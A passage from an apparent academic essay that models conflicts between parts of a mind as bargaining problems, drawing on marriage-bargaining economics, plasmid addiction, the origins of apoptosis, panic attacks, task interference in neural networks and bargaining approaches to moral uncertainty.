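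The planner also has to be able to stop rewarding a component that withholds effort. Doing less didn't reduce the New Jersey officers' salaries. If the novelist reads for pleasure every afternoon out of habit, curiosity gets its payoff of 4 whether or not it helps with the book. It then has no reason to work for a net 3, however patient it is.

Components differ greatly in how replaceable they are. In Salamon's account, the planner depends on the rest of the psyche for almost all its motivation, so it has no other source when its credit runs out. Curiosity is hard to replace in a novelist but less so in someone who enters data for a living, who may need only coffee and a target. A student who has lost all interest in an essay can often still write it out of fear the night before the deadline, and may hand in a passable essay without having given interest anything it wanted.

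## Damaging a resource that all components use

Fear of a deadline can replace interest as a student's motive for writing an essay, but it can't replace sleep, attention or memory, which every component depends on. A component that the others could easily do without may therefore still have some power over them if it can damage a shared resource.

Suppose a person's ambition wants to work until midnight, and their taste for company wants to be out with friends until one. Both will do better tomorrow if the person sleeps. Each contributes to sleep by giving up part of its evening, but would prefer the other to give up more. If they stop cooperating, the person will be tired, and neither can leave to avoid the effects.

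### A cold marriage

Economists met this problem when they studied couples. The first bargaining models of marriage, from the early 1980s, used divorce as the disagreement point. Lundberg and Pollak (1993), in *Separate Spheres Bargaining and the Marriage Market*, proposed that spouses who can't agree stay married but stop coordinating. Each follows traditional gender roles and ignores the other's wishes. Bergstrom (1995), in *A Survey of Theories of the Family*, wrote that such a couple can expect "harsh words and burnt toast" until one of them makes the next offer.

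Such a couple has too few shared goods, which benefit both spouses whoever pays for them. Pollak (2011) explains why in *Comment on Mary Anne Case's Enforcing Bargains in an Ongoing Marriage*. If a father decides alone to spend another £1 on his child, he has £1 less for himself. If the parents agree to spend it together, each gives up only 50p. Without an agreement, the parents spend so little on the child that both would gain if each spent more.

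A cold marriage gives each spouse a deadlock payoff, since the couple can live this way and still make up next week. Divorce still limits what they can agree to, because neither spouse would accept a deal worse than divorce, as Pollak (2007) points out in *Bargaining Around the Hearth*.

In *Separate-Spheres Bargaining and the Marriage Market*, a later book chapter, Lundberg and Pollak argue that when only one spouse would prefer divorce to a cold marriage, the fallback depends on the law. It is divorce if either spouse can end the marriage alone, and the cold marriage if both have to consent.

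A component cannot leave its agent, just as a spouse cannot leave a marriage in a country without divorce. If cooperation fails, the component has to live with the result, and the only limit on how bad that can get is its security level, the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other components do.

### From the wallet to the purse

In the late 1970s, a change in British child benefits moved a substantial payment from husbands to wives, which let economists test whether divorce was the only fallback that mattered.

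The change made little difference to what a couple had in total. Nor did it much affect what either spouse would have after a divorce, if the mother would have kept the children and received the benefit under both systems. If couples bargained only from what each would get after a divorce, their spending should not have changed. But a wife in a cold marriage would now control more money herself. If her fallback was a cold marriage rather than divorce, the couple's spending should have moved towards what she wanted.

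Lundberg, Pollak and Wales (1997), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, found such a shift in survey data on family spending. Couples began to spend more on women's and children's clothing relative to men's clothing at about the time of the reform. The result counts against the view that divorce is the only fallback, and against the older assumption that families pool all their income and spend it the same way no matter who received it.

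But the timing could be a coincidence. *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?* (Hotchkiss, 2005) found that childless couples also began to spend relatively more on women's clothing, although the reform did not affect them. Women's clothes may have been taking a larger share of everyone's budget for some other reason. Hotchkiss concluded that the data could not rule out either bargaining or pooling.

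Evidence on other kinds of spending supports bargaining more strongly. *British Tax Credit Simplification, the Intra-household Distribution of Income and Family Consumption* (Fisher, 2014) describes a later study of the same reform, in which families with children spent more of their income on toys, pocket money and meals out, and less on cigars, pipe tobacco and snuff. Married couples without children showed no similar shifts.

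Fisher also examined a 2003 reform that moved tax credits for children from the main earner's wages to the parent the couple named as the children's carer. He compared low-income couples with middle-income couples, whom the reform was less likely to affect. The low-income couples spent more on toys and musical instruments and less on gambling. Spending on things the whole family shared changed the most, rising for the home and falling for holidays. Fisher found no effect on broad categories of spending, only on particular goods within them.

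We can learn more about the fallback from these studies than from the wage studies. Chiappori and colleagues found strong evidence for limited commitment among married couples in the United States, but they relied on changes in wages. A higher wage would make a spouse better off both after a divorce and in a cold marriage, so it can't show which of the two the couple treats as the fallback. The child benefit mainly changed how well off a spouse would be in a cold marriage.

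Even in a cold marriage, moving money between spouses doesn't always matter. Bergstrom explains that if both parents are buying things for the child and £10 moves from the father to the mother, he spends £10 less on the child and she spends £10 more, so nothing changes for anyone. The transfer matters if only one of them pays for the child, as the idea of separate spheres suggests. Among components, too, who controls a resource may matter less than whether each component has its own area of responsibility.

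Lundberg and Pollak add that the effect might not last. If couples could sign binding agreements before marrying, a man whose future wife would receive the benefit would promise her that much less, and the reform would make no difference to new marriages. Drives are more like existing marriages, because they never chose each other in a market and so had no chance to offset a later change in this way.

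### Choosing how cold to be

In Lundberg and Pollak's model, social custom determines the form a cold marriage takes, whereas in Chavas and Klein's *Estimating Intra-Household Bargaining Power When Outside Options Are Endogenous* (2020), the spouses choose it. Each spouse first chooses a threat, which can be anything from neglecting chores to divorce, violence or damage to the family's productive assets. They then bargain over how to share what the household has.

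A more damaging threat gives the spouse who makes it more control over the family's decisions, but carrying it out leaves the family with less to share. Each spouse therefore increases the threatened damage until the gain from a little more control equals the possible loss from a poorer household. Chavas and Klein give the example of a farmer who refuses to share fertilizer with their spouse. They cite data from Burkina Faso in which moving some fertilizer from men's plots to women's would have raised household income by 6 percent on average.

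Some people do carry out very damaging threats. Chavas and Klein discuss a study of northern Ecuador in 2011, where 35 percent of married men abused their wives and few of those marriages ended in divorce. The study's model implies that abuse reduced what the women could produce but increased the men's share enough to leave the men with more. A wife could in principle offer her husband something to stop, but he might already be taking so much that she had too little left to offer.

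In Chavas and Klein's model, a threat can increase a spouse's control even if that spouse never acts on it. Families where a man might become violent therefore divide things differently from families where he would not. This is plausible, but only if the other spouse believes the threat. A component that threatened to ruin the person's sleep would also have trouble being believed, because it would be tired too.

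### Two components and one resource

A small example shows how much depends on the kind of damage. Let ambition and the taste for company each pay an amount g into a shared resource, such as sleep. The resource G is the total they pay in. Each then gets

payoff = 2√G − g

The square root means that the first hour of sleep is worth more than the eighth.

If they agree on the total that is best for them jointly, they maximize 4√G − G. One more unit of G adds 2/√G to their joint benefit and takes 1 from them, so they stop at G = 4. Each contributes 2 and gets 2√4 − 2 = 2.

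If each decides alone, it counts only its own benefit from one more unit, which is 1/√G, and stops contributing once G reaches 1. If they split this smaller total equally, each contributes 0.5 and gets 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. This is the cold marriage, where they have a quarter of the resource they would have had by agreement.

Ambition and the taste for company need not contribute equally. If the taste for company contributes nothing, ambition does best by contributing the whole 1 itself, which leaves it with 2 − 1 = 1. If the resource is destroyed, both get 0.

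Now suppose they have an agreement and ambition breaks it by paying nothing. The other's payment still provides G = 2, so ambition gets 2√2, or about 2.83, that day. It keeps to the agreement if

2 ≥ (1 − β) × 2.83 + β × f

where β is its discount factor and f is what it gets per day afterwards.

| What follows the defection | f | Lowest β at which cooperation holds |
|---|---|---|
| Both pay only what suits them | 1.5 | 0.62 |
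| The defector has to pay for everything | 1 | 0.45 |
| Someone destroys the resource | 0 | 0.29 |

The gain from defecting is the same in every row. A component with a discount factor of 0.5 would break the agreement if it expected ordinary neglect but keep it if it expected to carry the whole load.

Del Boca and Flinn (2009), in *Endogeneous Household Interaction*, apply this reasoning to real couples. In their model, spouses divide their time between paid work, leisure and housework, which produces a good they share. If either breaks their agreement, both permanently switch to doing what suits them individually, as in the first row of the table. Each couple has a critical discount factor, below which they never cooperate. Del Boca and Flinn fitted the model to data on how couples spent their time and found that only a small percentage could not sustain cooperation.

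The model also implies that a small change in wages can greatly affect how a couple spend their time if it moves them across the critical value. Similarly, a slightly longer commute might end a workable truce between someone's ambition and their social life.

### Neglect

The first two rows of the table involve only neglect, in which a component stops contributing to the shared resource. A threat of neglect is easy to believe because the component keeps what it would have contributed.

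Ordinary neglect is credible because neither component would gain by contributing more while the other contributed 0.5. The second row is credible too. Once ambition contributes 1, an extra unit of sleep is worth slightly less to the taste for company than the evening it would have to give up, so it does better by contributing nothing. It then gets 2√1 − 0 = 2, the same as under the agreement, so it can punish ambition indefinitely at no loss to itself.

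This position is difficult to get into, because ambition could equally well refuse to give up time for sleep and wait for the taste for company to do so instead. Until one of them gives in, the person doesn't sleep. A household has the same problem when two people each wait for the other to wash the dishes. The one who minds dirty dishes less will probably win, even if they both use the kitchen equally.

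Which component neglects the shared resource also affects what each can negotiate. Agreement is worth 4 in total. If ambition and the taste for company would each get 1.5 in a deadlock, they split the remaining 1 equally and get 2 each. If ambition has to maintain the resource alone during the dispute, the deadlock payoffs are 1 for ambition and 2 for the taste for company. They again split the remaining 1 equally, so ambition gets 1.5 and the taste for company gets 2.5.

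### Sabotage

Sabotage means damaging the resource to affect the others. It would deter defection more strongly than neglect, as the third row shows, but the saboteur uses the resource too. If the taste for company wrecked the person's sleep to punish ambition, it would get 0, although it could get 1.5 or 2 by neglecting sleep instead.

It can technically be an equilibrium for both components to wreck the person's sleep, because neither could save it by stopping alone, so neither would have a reason to stop. This holds only if wrecking it takes no effort. If it took even slight effort, each component would prefer to leave the job to the other.

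Sabotaging for a shorter time and then returning to the equal agreement doesn't help much either. The damage hurts both components equally, so a saboteur that could get 1.5 by settling for neglect won't carry out sabotage that leaves ambition with less than 1.5. Any sabotage it would carry out therefore punishes ambition no more than ordinary neglect does. A special reward for the saboteur afterwards could support a harsher punishment, as it could when the planner silenced hunger.

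Equal damage also doesn't improve either component's terms, because in this kind of bargaining a threat helps the party making it only if it would hurt the other party more. If the deadlock payoffs drop from 1.5 each to 0 each, the two components still split the total of 4 evenly and get 2 each.

Components often depend on a resource to different degrees. A craving for alcohol needs very little memory or concentration, while a plan to finish a law degree needs a lot of both. Suppose that damaging memory and concentration would reduce the plan's deadlock payoff from 1.5 to 0.5 and the craving's from 1.5 to 1.2. The craving's share of the 4 would then rise from 2 to 2.35. But its threat to do the damage would still not be credible, because carrying it out during a dispute would reduce the craving's own payoff from 1.5 to 1.2.

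The threat becomes credible if the damage comes from something the craving wants anyway. If drinking through the dispute gives the craving 1.6, it doesn't need to threaten. It drinks, the planner can't concentrate, and the craving's share rises to 2.55. The planner has the same reason to make concessions whether or not the craving intended the damage, provided the craving would drink less in exchange.

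People also punish each other at their own expense when they are angry. Pollak mentions experiments in which one person proposes how to divide some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Many people reject unfair offers, although accepting would leave them richer. A component similarly willing to retaliate could credibly threaten to damage a resource it needed. But the people in these experiments were responding to someone else's unfairness, which doesn't show that the parts of a person resent one another.

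Some apparent sabotage is easier to explain as overuse. Someone who keeps replaying an argument with their landlord can't concentrate on work, and the worry may seem to be retaliating for being neglected. But the same worry will probably return on a long train journey, when the person has nothing else to do. Sabotage would be pointless then, since no other component needs the attention. If the worry returns just as readily on the train, it is using attention for its own purposes, and the lost work is a side effect.

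### Interference between tasks in a network

The same distinction applies to neural networks. A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts to reduce errors. If the network uses some of the same parameters for two tasks, A and B, changing them to improve its performance on A can worsen its performance on B. Researchers call this interference.

The calculation behind it is short. For each task, the gradient lists how quickly its error rises as each parameter increases. A training step on task A moves the parameters a small distance, set by a step size η, in the direction that reduces A's error fastest. The effect on the other task is approximately

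change in B's error = −η × (gradient of A · gradient of B)

The dot means we multiply the two gradients parameter by parameter and add the results. If the total is positive, training on A also improves B, and if it is negative, training on A makes B worse. If the tasks depend on entirely separate parameters, the total is zero and neither affects the other.

Suppose two tasks share one parameter, w. Task A's error is (w − 3)², which is lowest at w = 3, and task B's error is (w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1. At w = 0, raising w reduces both errors, so training on either task helps the other. At w = 2, both errors are 1, and raising w reduces A's error but increases B's. One training step on A with learning rate η = 0.1 moves w to 2.2, which lowers A's error to 0.64 and raises B's to 1.44.

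B has lost something, but A has not punished B. The step depended on A's error, the current value of w and the step size, and it would have been the same if B had never existed.

Interference can still lower the payoff of what a theorist calls a component. Under Lee, Kondor and Ngo's (2025) definition, a component does worse when the network produces outcomes to which the component gave a low probability, and training on something else could easily cause that. The persona vectors in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) continue to change during training, but a change in the direction for sycophancy would not show that another trait had attacked it. Interference counts as a side effect of training unless there is evidence that it depends on how a task is treated.

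One way to look for such a response is to give task A less weight in training. If A were retaliating for poor treatment, B's performance should get worse. In the example, ordinary interference would make it better. When the two tasks have equal weight, training settles at w = 2, where B's error is 1. If A's weight falls to a quarter, training settles at w = 1.5, and B's error falls to 0.25.

Even if B did get worse, the cause might not be retaliation. Translation from French might rely on grammar the network had learned mainly from Spanish, for example, so less training on Spanish would make the French worse too. To rule this out, a researcher would have to hold the parameters and training steps fixed and change only what the network could detect about how it was treating Spanish. If the French got worse only when the network could detect that it was neglecting Spanish, the damage would begin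 to look like a threat. Without such a response, the interference gives the Spanish task no leverage, because the task can't stop it in return for better treatment.

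## Triggering a breakdown of the whole agent

A person can carry on for months with poor sleep and a wandering mind, but if the damage gets bad enough, they may stop functioning altogether. They might panic on the way to work, or collapse from exhaustion and spend two weeks in bed, too ill to work and too restless to enjoy the break. No component gets what it wants during a breakdown, but one could still gain from the risk of a breakdown if the others have more to lose.

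### How a risk of collapse changes the split

Negotiations can end without either side planning it. Muthoo (1999), in *Risk of Breakdown*, mentions bargainers who get fed up and walk out unpredictably. He also imagines two firms haggling over a new technology until an outsider invents a better one, which leaves them nothing to share.

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, compared impatience and the risk that talks will break down as reasons to settle quickly. As either reason becomes very weak, the outcome approaches the Nash bargaining solution. When the reason is the risk of breakdown, the disagreement point is what each party would get if talks broke down.

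Suppose that a person's need for rest and their ambition have 100 to divide. A collapse would give rest −10 and ambition −50. They take turns to propose a division, and each refusal carries a probability α that the person collapses for good. Let x be rest's share when rest proposes and y its share when ambition proposes. Each proposer offers just enough to make accepting as good as refusing:

y = (1 − α)x − 10α

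100 − x = (1 − α)(100 − y) − 50α

With α at 0.01, rest gets 70.4 when it proposes and 69.6 when ambition does. As α shrinks, both figures approach 70, and ambition's share approaches 30.

As with deadlock payoffs, splitting the gain equally gives the same answer. A deal is worth 100 in total and a collapse −60, so rest and ambition gain 160 by agreeing. Each gets its collapse payoff plus half the gain, which is −10 + 80 = 70 for rest and −50 + 80 = 30 for ambition.

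If −10 and −50 were outside options instead, neither would be worth taking and the split would be 50–50. A breakdown, however, can happen whether or not it benefits anyone. A higher breakdown payoff therefore always improves a player's share, even if the payoff is far below what the player gets from the deal, as Osborne (2018) points out in the lecture notes *ECO2030*.

| Rest's breakdown payoff | Ambition's breakdown payoff | Rest gets | Ambition gets |
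|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| −10 | −50 | 70 | 30 |
| −60 | −100 | 70 | 30 |
| −50 | −10 | 30 | 70 |
| −10 | −150 | 100 | 0 |

Only the gap between the two payoffs matters. A worse collapse doesn't help rest unless it is worse for ambition by a larger amount.

The last row shows a limit of the formula, which would give rest 120 out of 100. Manzini and Mariotti point out in *The effect of disagreement on noncooperative bargaining* that the standard model assumes a breakdown is no worse than the worst agreement, and that dropping this assumption changes the possible agreements. Here both parties would rather get nothing from a deal than have the agent collapse. The 70–30 split still holds because both shares lie between 0 and 100, but in the last row a collapse is so bad for ambition that it accepts a share of 0.

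Risk aversion also reduces a party's share. If a breakdown gave both parties nothing, and one of them valued its share at the square root of its size, that party would get only 33 of the 100. In the model in Rasmusen's *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020), both players choose how tough to be, toughness creates the risk of breakdown, and the more risk-averse player again gets less.

### Collapses that pass

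Many collapses are temporary. After two weeks in bed, the person goes back to work and the same dispute resumes. If the losses from such a collapse are the same as before, a 1 percent risk of one at each refusal means an average loss per refusal of 0.1 for rest and 0.5 for ambition.

This small difference can give rest everything. Suppose rest expects a share x when it proposes. When ambition proposes, it can offer rest x − 0.1, because rest would lose 0.1 by refusing, and keep 100 − x + 0.1. But ambition would lose 0.5 by refusing rest's proposal in order to make that offer, so rest needs to leave it only 100 − x − 0.4. Rest can therefore ask for x + 0.4, and the same argument applies to each higher share until rest has the whole 100.

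Impatience prevents this. If each round of delay also makes any deal worth 1 percent less, the equations are the same as for a permanent collapse and the split returns to about 70–30. To predict the split, a theorist therefore has to know how impatient the components are as well as how much each would suffer.

### Why would a component risk it?

Rest is part of the same person as ambition and would be worse off after a collapse than under any deal, so it cannot credibly threaten to cause a collapse deliberately. Similarly, in Kirk's model of a client state, the possibility of collapse restrains the hegemon, but the client never chooses to collapse.

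Schelling (1980) devotes a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* to a way around this problem, the "threat that leaves something to chance". History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* recounts an example from another of his books, in which two climbers roped together at the edge of a crevasse are arguing heatedly. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can move closer to the edge, where they might both slip. The article gives a similar example in which two people stand on a cliff and the first to give in loses a prize. Whoever is willing to run the higher risk of an accidental fall wins.

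The same numbers show how this could work for rest. Suppose ambition offers 50 and rest demands 70. If rest holds out and ambition eventually gives in, rest gets 70, but there is a probability p that the person collapses first. Holding out is better for rest than accepting 50 if

70(1 − p) − 10p > 50

which is true for any p below 0.25. Ambition can keep 50 if rest gives in, or concede and keep 30. Holding out is better for ambition if

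50(1 − p) − 50p > 30

which is true only below 0.2. Rest is therefore willing to run a risk of between 20 and 25 percent that ambition is not. It would never choose certain collapse, or even a 60 percent chance of one.

A climber can see how close the edge is and step back. A component needs a similar way to raise the risk of a breakdown gradually, and the other components have to notice. Someone who works late every night for a year may not know whether their chance of collapsing next month is 2 percent or 20. If their ambition responds only to dangers they can detect, an unnoticed risk makes a collapse more likely without giving their desire for rest any bargaining advantage.

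### A toxin that outlasts its antidote

A collapse could also be automatic, so that no component has to decide to carry out the threat. Some bacteria contain such a mechanism.

A plasmid is a small piece of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium, separately from the chromosome. When the bacterium divides, one daughter cell sometimes fails to inherit a copy. Many plasmids carry one gene for a toxin and another for an antitoxin that blocks it. *A mathematician's guide to plasmids* explains that the antitoxin breaks down faster than the toxin. Cells with the plasmid keep making both, but a cell without it can't replace the antitoxin, so the toxin left over from its parent kills it.

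Biologists call this plasmid addiction. Fraikin and Van Melderen (2024) were the first to observe it in living cells, in *Single-cell evidence for plasmid addiction mediated by toxin–antitoxin systems*. They attached a fluorescent label to a plasmid in *E. coli* and filmed the cells as they divided. Divisions produced a cell with no plasmid about as often without the toxin system (29 of about 32,000) as with it (31 of about 29,000). The toxin therefore did not prevent the loss, but it damaged the DNA of cells that had already lost the plasmid.

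Such losses were too rare to show what happened to the cells, so Fraikin and Van Melderen engineered bacteria to cut up the plasmid at a chosen time. Removing a plasmid with no toxin system did not reduce the number of viable cells, but removing one with the system reduced it by 68 percent. When they tracked individual cells, 46 percent survived by repairing the damage. Six other toxin systems were deadlier.

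The mechanism completely solves the credibility problem because the toxin works without any decision. But unlike an ordinary threat, it kills cells that never refused an offer and usually lost the plasmid by accident. Those cells also cannot get the antitoxin back by behaving differently.

The threat affects the population over many generations, if it has any effect at all. Suppose carrying a plasmid slows a bacterium's growth by 5 percent. Without a toxin, cells that lose the plasmid would take over, because they would grow at a rate of 1 instead of 0.95. If a toxin lets only 46 percent of them survive, the average payoff from losing the plasmid is at most 0.46, which is less than the 0.95 from keeping it. *To be or not to be* describes this as pressure on the host to keep the addictive genes and pass them on. In terms of the participation constraint, the toxin lowers the host's fallback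 payoff and leaves the plasmid's payoff from separation at zero.

The plasmid's lineage can also gain when the toxin kills a cell. *The plasmid-host fitness landscape*, a 2026 review, points out that the toxin removes competitors. The dead cell contained no plasmid, and its death leaves more food and space for sister cells that do contain copies. A drive such as hunger or ambition has no copies in other people that benefit when its own agent collapses. An automatic trigger could make a drive's threat credible, but the plasmid's case doesn't show that a drive would gain from having one.

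### Slave revolt or upkeep

Mitochondria are closer to a component that cannot leave. They supply most of the energy in our cells and descend from bacteria that began living inside another cell more than a billion years ago. They also help kill the cell during programmed cell death (apoptosis), when their outer membranes leak proteins that dismantle the cell.

Neil Blackstone and Thomas Kirkwood asked in 2003 whether mitochondria's role in cell death was a "slave revolt" or a way of maintaining the community of cells. On the first view, the ancestors of mitochondria used the power to kill against their hosts. On the second, cell death benefits the larger organism by removing cells that are damaged, infected or dividing too much.

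The early partners could probably still separate, so leaving was a real outside option at that stage. Blackstone (2016), in *An Evolutionary Framework for Understanding the Origin of Eukaryotes*, argues that in many early groups conflict overpowered cooperation and the members went back to living freely. The ancestors of mitochondria may also have had subtler ways to influence a host. Defrancesco, in *Death in the Balance*, describes a proposal by Blackstone and Douglas Green that by-products of their energy production could alter the host by raising its mutation rate.

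Guido Kroemer proposed the most explicit version of the revolt theory in 1997. According to Technology Networks' *Evolution of Programmed Cell Death Dates Back to 1.8 Billion Years Ago*, he suggested that the ancestors of mitochondria made both toxins and antitoxins, so a host that got rid of these ancestors would die, much like a bacterium that loses its plasmid. *Ancestral State Reconstruction of the Apoptosis Machinery in the Common Ancestor* describes a possible arms race in which the invader released toxins, the host evolved proteins that blocked some of them, and the invader evolved other proteins that disabled the blockers.

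McGrath (2023), in *Unlocking the Ancient Origins of Cell Death*, reports that many of the proteins involved in cell death may date from the time when cells domesticated mitochondria. *Apoptosis as an evolutionary battleground*, a 2026 review, reports that some core components resemble bacterial toxin–antitoxin systems. This resemblance supports the idea that these components began as weapons, but not that they were used to extract better terms. Technology Networks also describes a rival account in which the host was a predator and the bacteria made toxins to avoid being eaten. The same proteins could have survived from either kind of conflict.

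Researchers also disagree about whether cell death originated with mitochondria. *The Distribution of Genes Associated With Regulated Cell Death* contrasts the mitochondrial theory with one in which apoptosis emerged along with multicellular life, as a social control on which cells survive. It also reports that in single-celled organisms, the distribution of cell-death genes does not correlate with the type of mitochondria. This counts against a simple version of the revolt theory, though organisms could have lost or reused the genes since.

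The case for upkeep is stronger for cells today. *Cooperation and Conflict in the Evolution of Genomes, Cells, and Multicellular Organisms* (Lachmann, Blackstone and colleagues, 2003) describes programmed cell death as one way an organism limits conflict among its cells, since it can stop a rogue cell from growing into a cancer. Mitochondria also have little ability to act against the cell. Their bacterial ancestor had hundreds or thousands of protein-coding genes, and mammalian mitochondria have kept 13. The gene for the protein that exports their energy to the rest of the cell is always in the nucleus, so a mutation in a mitochondrion can't disable it and leave the energy in the mitochondrion.

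Both views could be right about different periods. *The concepts and origins of cell mortality* combines them in an account where early partners could poison or weaken the whole group, and this threat of death limited selfish behaviour until a stable cell emerged. "Threat" is an analogy here. Early cells did not consider and refuse offers, so the 70–30 formula does not apply to them. The analogy is useful only for showing that partnerships can last longer if ending them is fatal.

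### Panic and dissociation

Suppose Maria has a panic attack before every presentation at work, and the attacks stop when her manager excuses her from presenting. It looks as if a frightened component threatened to shut her down and her planning component gave in.

A breakdown that eases once the person meets a neglected need could be a threat or an ordinary failure under strain. A fuse that blows when someone runs a heater and an oven together also stops blowing when they turn off the heater, though the fuse isn't bargaining.

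A promise might help to distinguish a breakdown that is a bid for something from one that is not. If a collapse from exhaustion were a bid for more rest, a believable promise of a holiday next month should bring some relief immediately, whereas a person who is simply short of sleep will feel no better until they get some. This test works less well for panic, because fear is partly about the future. A promise that Friday's presentation will be her last could calm Maria even if no part of her had been bargaining.

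Another approach is to compare cases where a concession is possible with cases where it isn't. A passenger who panics on a train can get off at the next station, but one who panics on a flight over the Atlantic can't. A component that chose its threats carefully would make them only on the train. An automatic trigger or a plain failure would cause attacks in both places. Equally frequent attacks would therefore be evidence against a chosen threat, but they wouldn't show which of the other two explanations is right.

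To tell an automatic threat from a failure, we would need to know why the trigger exists. The plasmid's toxin exists because plasmids that had it lasted longer over many generations. A person could acquire something similar by learning. If Maria's attacks became more frequent after one first got her out of a presentation, and less frequent once they stopped getting her out of presentations, their consequences would be helping to sustain them. If their frequency depended only on her stress, failure would be the better explanation.

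Dissociation, a feeling of being cut off from oneself or one's surroundings, can look like a breakdown of the whole agent but may be a takeover by one component. Someone who goes numb during a family argument may be unable to think or speak, but if the numbness spares them pain, the component that wanted to avoid the pain has got what it wanted. The value of that takeover would depend on how long the numbness lasted and what happened afterwards.

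A component can gain from a breakdown it doesn't control. Suppose a person gets a migraine whenever they skip lunch. The migraine makes them too sick to eat, so hunger suffers too, but the planner loses a whole afternoon's work. After a few of these afternoons, the person starts taking a proper lunch break. Hunger now gets a meal every day because of the migraines, though it neither caused nor wanted them. It may lose this gain if the person finds a pill that prevents the migraines.

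## Fallback points chosen by the theorist

A person who gets a migraine after every missed lunch can observe what an internal dispute over lunch leads to. Most formal models of agents with several parts include no such event but still require a disagreement point, so the theorist chooses one. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the same gap in machine learning, where a designer has to specify each party's fallback but usually leaves it implicit.

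### Moral theories as bargainers

Someone deciding where to give money may be torn between two moral theories, one that counts only human welfare and one that counts the welfare of all animals. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat such theories as the players in a bargaining problem. A theory's payoff from an action is how good the action is by that theory's standards. Its weight is the person's credence in it, meaning how likely the person thinks it is to be true. With two theories, the person should choose the action that maximizes

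(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂

where u is a theory's payoff from the action, d is its fallback payoff and p is its weight. If the weights are equal, this is the Nash bargaining solution.

The fallback is hard to identify because moral theories don't literally negotiate. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say there is no obvious fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree. They propose choosing whichever disagreement point leads to satisfactory advice, and they discuss three main candidates.

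The first fallback point, called the anti-utopia point, gives each theory its payoff from the available option it ranks lowest. The second is the random dictator, in which a lottery selects one theory, with chances equal to the person's credences, and the person does what that theory recommends. The third is doing nothing.

A person could hold the lottery or do nothing, but often couldn't bring about the anti-utopia point, which combines each theory's worst outcome. If one theory ranks giving to people lowest and the other ranks giving to animals lowest, no single donation is the worst option under both.

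### What the choice decides

Suppose the best available deals lie on a straight line from (1, 0), the best outcome for the first theory, to (0, 1), the best outcome for the second. The person has equal credence in both theories. If the fallback is (0, 0), each theory gets 0.5. If the fallback is instead doing nothing, which would give the first theory 0.4 and the second 0, each gets half of the remaining 0.6, so the first ends up with 0.7 and the second with 0.3. The person's credences and the available deals are the same in both cases.

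For any credences, the first theory's payoff on this line is

d₁ + p₁(1 − d₁ − d₂)

unless that falls outside the range from 0 to 1, in which case the theory gets whichever end is nearer.

| Disagreement point | Credence in each theory | First theory gets | Second theory gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the worst case for each | 50%, 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0.5), the random dictator | 50%, 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
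| (0.4, 0) | 50%, 50% | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| (0, 0) | 99%, 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| (−100, 0) | 99%, 1% | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, the person is almost sure that the first theory is true but acts entirely on the second, because the fallback is so bad by the first theory's standards that any deal is a huge improvement. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive the general condition for this and connect it with "fanaticism", in which a theory the person thinks is almost certainly false determines what they do. They say it is unclear whether real cases meet the condition, partly because that depends on the choice of disagreement point.

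Changing the bargaining formula can matter less than changing the fallback. In the earlier example of risk aversion, both parties had a fallback of 0, and one valued its share at the square root of its size. The Nash solution gave the other party two thirds. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* applies the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to the same problem, giving each party the same proportion of the most it could get. This reduces the other party's share to 61.8 percent.

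The worst case and the random dictator lead to the same bargain when the possible outcomes lie on a straight line, but may lead to different bargains otherwise. Suppose there is also a compromise worth 0.7 to each theory, and the person's credences in the two theories are 60 and 40 percent. With the worst case as the fallback, bargaining leads to the compromise. The random dictator gives the first theory a better fallback than the second, 0.6 against 0.4, so bargaining leads to an outcome worth about 0.74 to the first theory and 0.61 to the second.

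The anti-utopia point can also depend on options that nobody would choose. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Abdullah has to choose between grant applications. He is unsure whether all animals matter morally or only humans do.

| Application | If all animals matter | If only humans matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
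| Eradicating a disease that mostly affects humans | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah has equal credence in the two theories. Without the rat experiment, the worst case is (10, 0). Eradicating the disease improves on it by 5 and 9, a product of 45, while the other two applications have a product of 0. Adding the rat experiment moves the worst case to (−50, 0). The product is now 60 × 10 = 600 for cash and 65 × 9 = 585 for eradicating the disease, so Abdullah should give cash instead, even though he would never fund the rat experiment. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest avoiding this switch by looking for the worst case only among options that no other option beats on both theories.

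### Giving each theory a share of the money

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, start with a model of a market in which each theory owns a share of the person's resources, in proportion to the person's credence in it. If the theories make no deal, each share goes to whatever that theory recommends.

In one example, Jane is torn between a theory that favours giving her fortune to a deworming programme and one that favours giving it to local soup kitchens. There are no gains from trade between the theories, so Jane divides her money in proportion to her credences. In another example, she is equally torn between a theory on which creating happy people is good and one on which it is wrong. If she spends half her money on fertility treatment and half on contraception, the effects cancel out and the result is worth 0 on both theories. Spending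 everything on malaria nets is worth 3 on each theory, so the bargain is to fund the nets.

Many choices involve nothing that a person can divide, and for these Kaczmarek and colleagues give each theory a lottery ticket, which makes the fallback a random dictator again. Suppose a person could stop a runaway trolley from killing two people by pushing a man in front of it, and has 10 percent credence in a theory that recommends this. No deal between the theories is possible, so the lottery leaves a 10 percent chance that the person kills him. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Kaczmarek and colleagues also offer a version in which the person does whatever the lottery was most likely to select.

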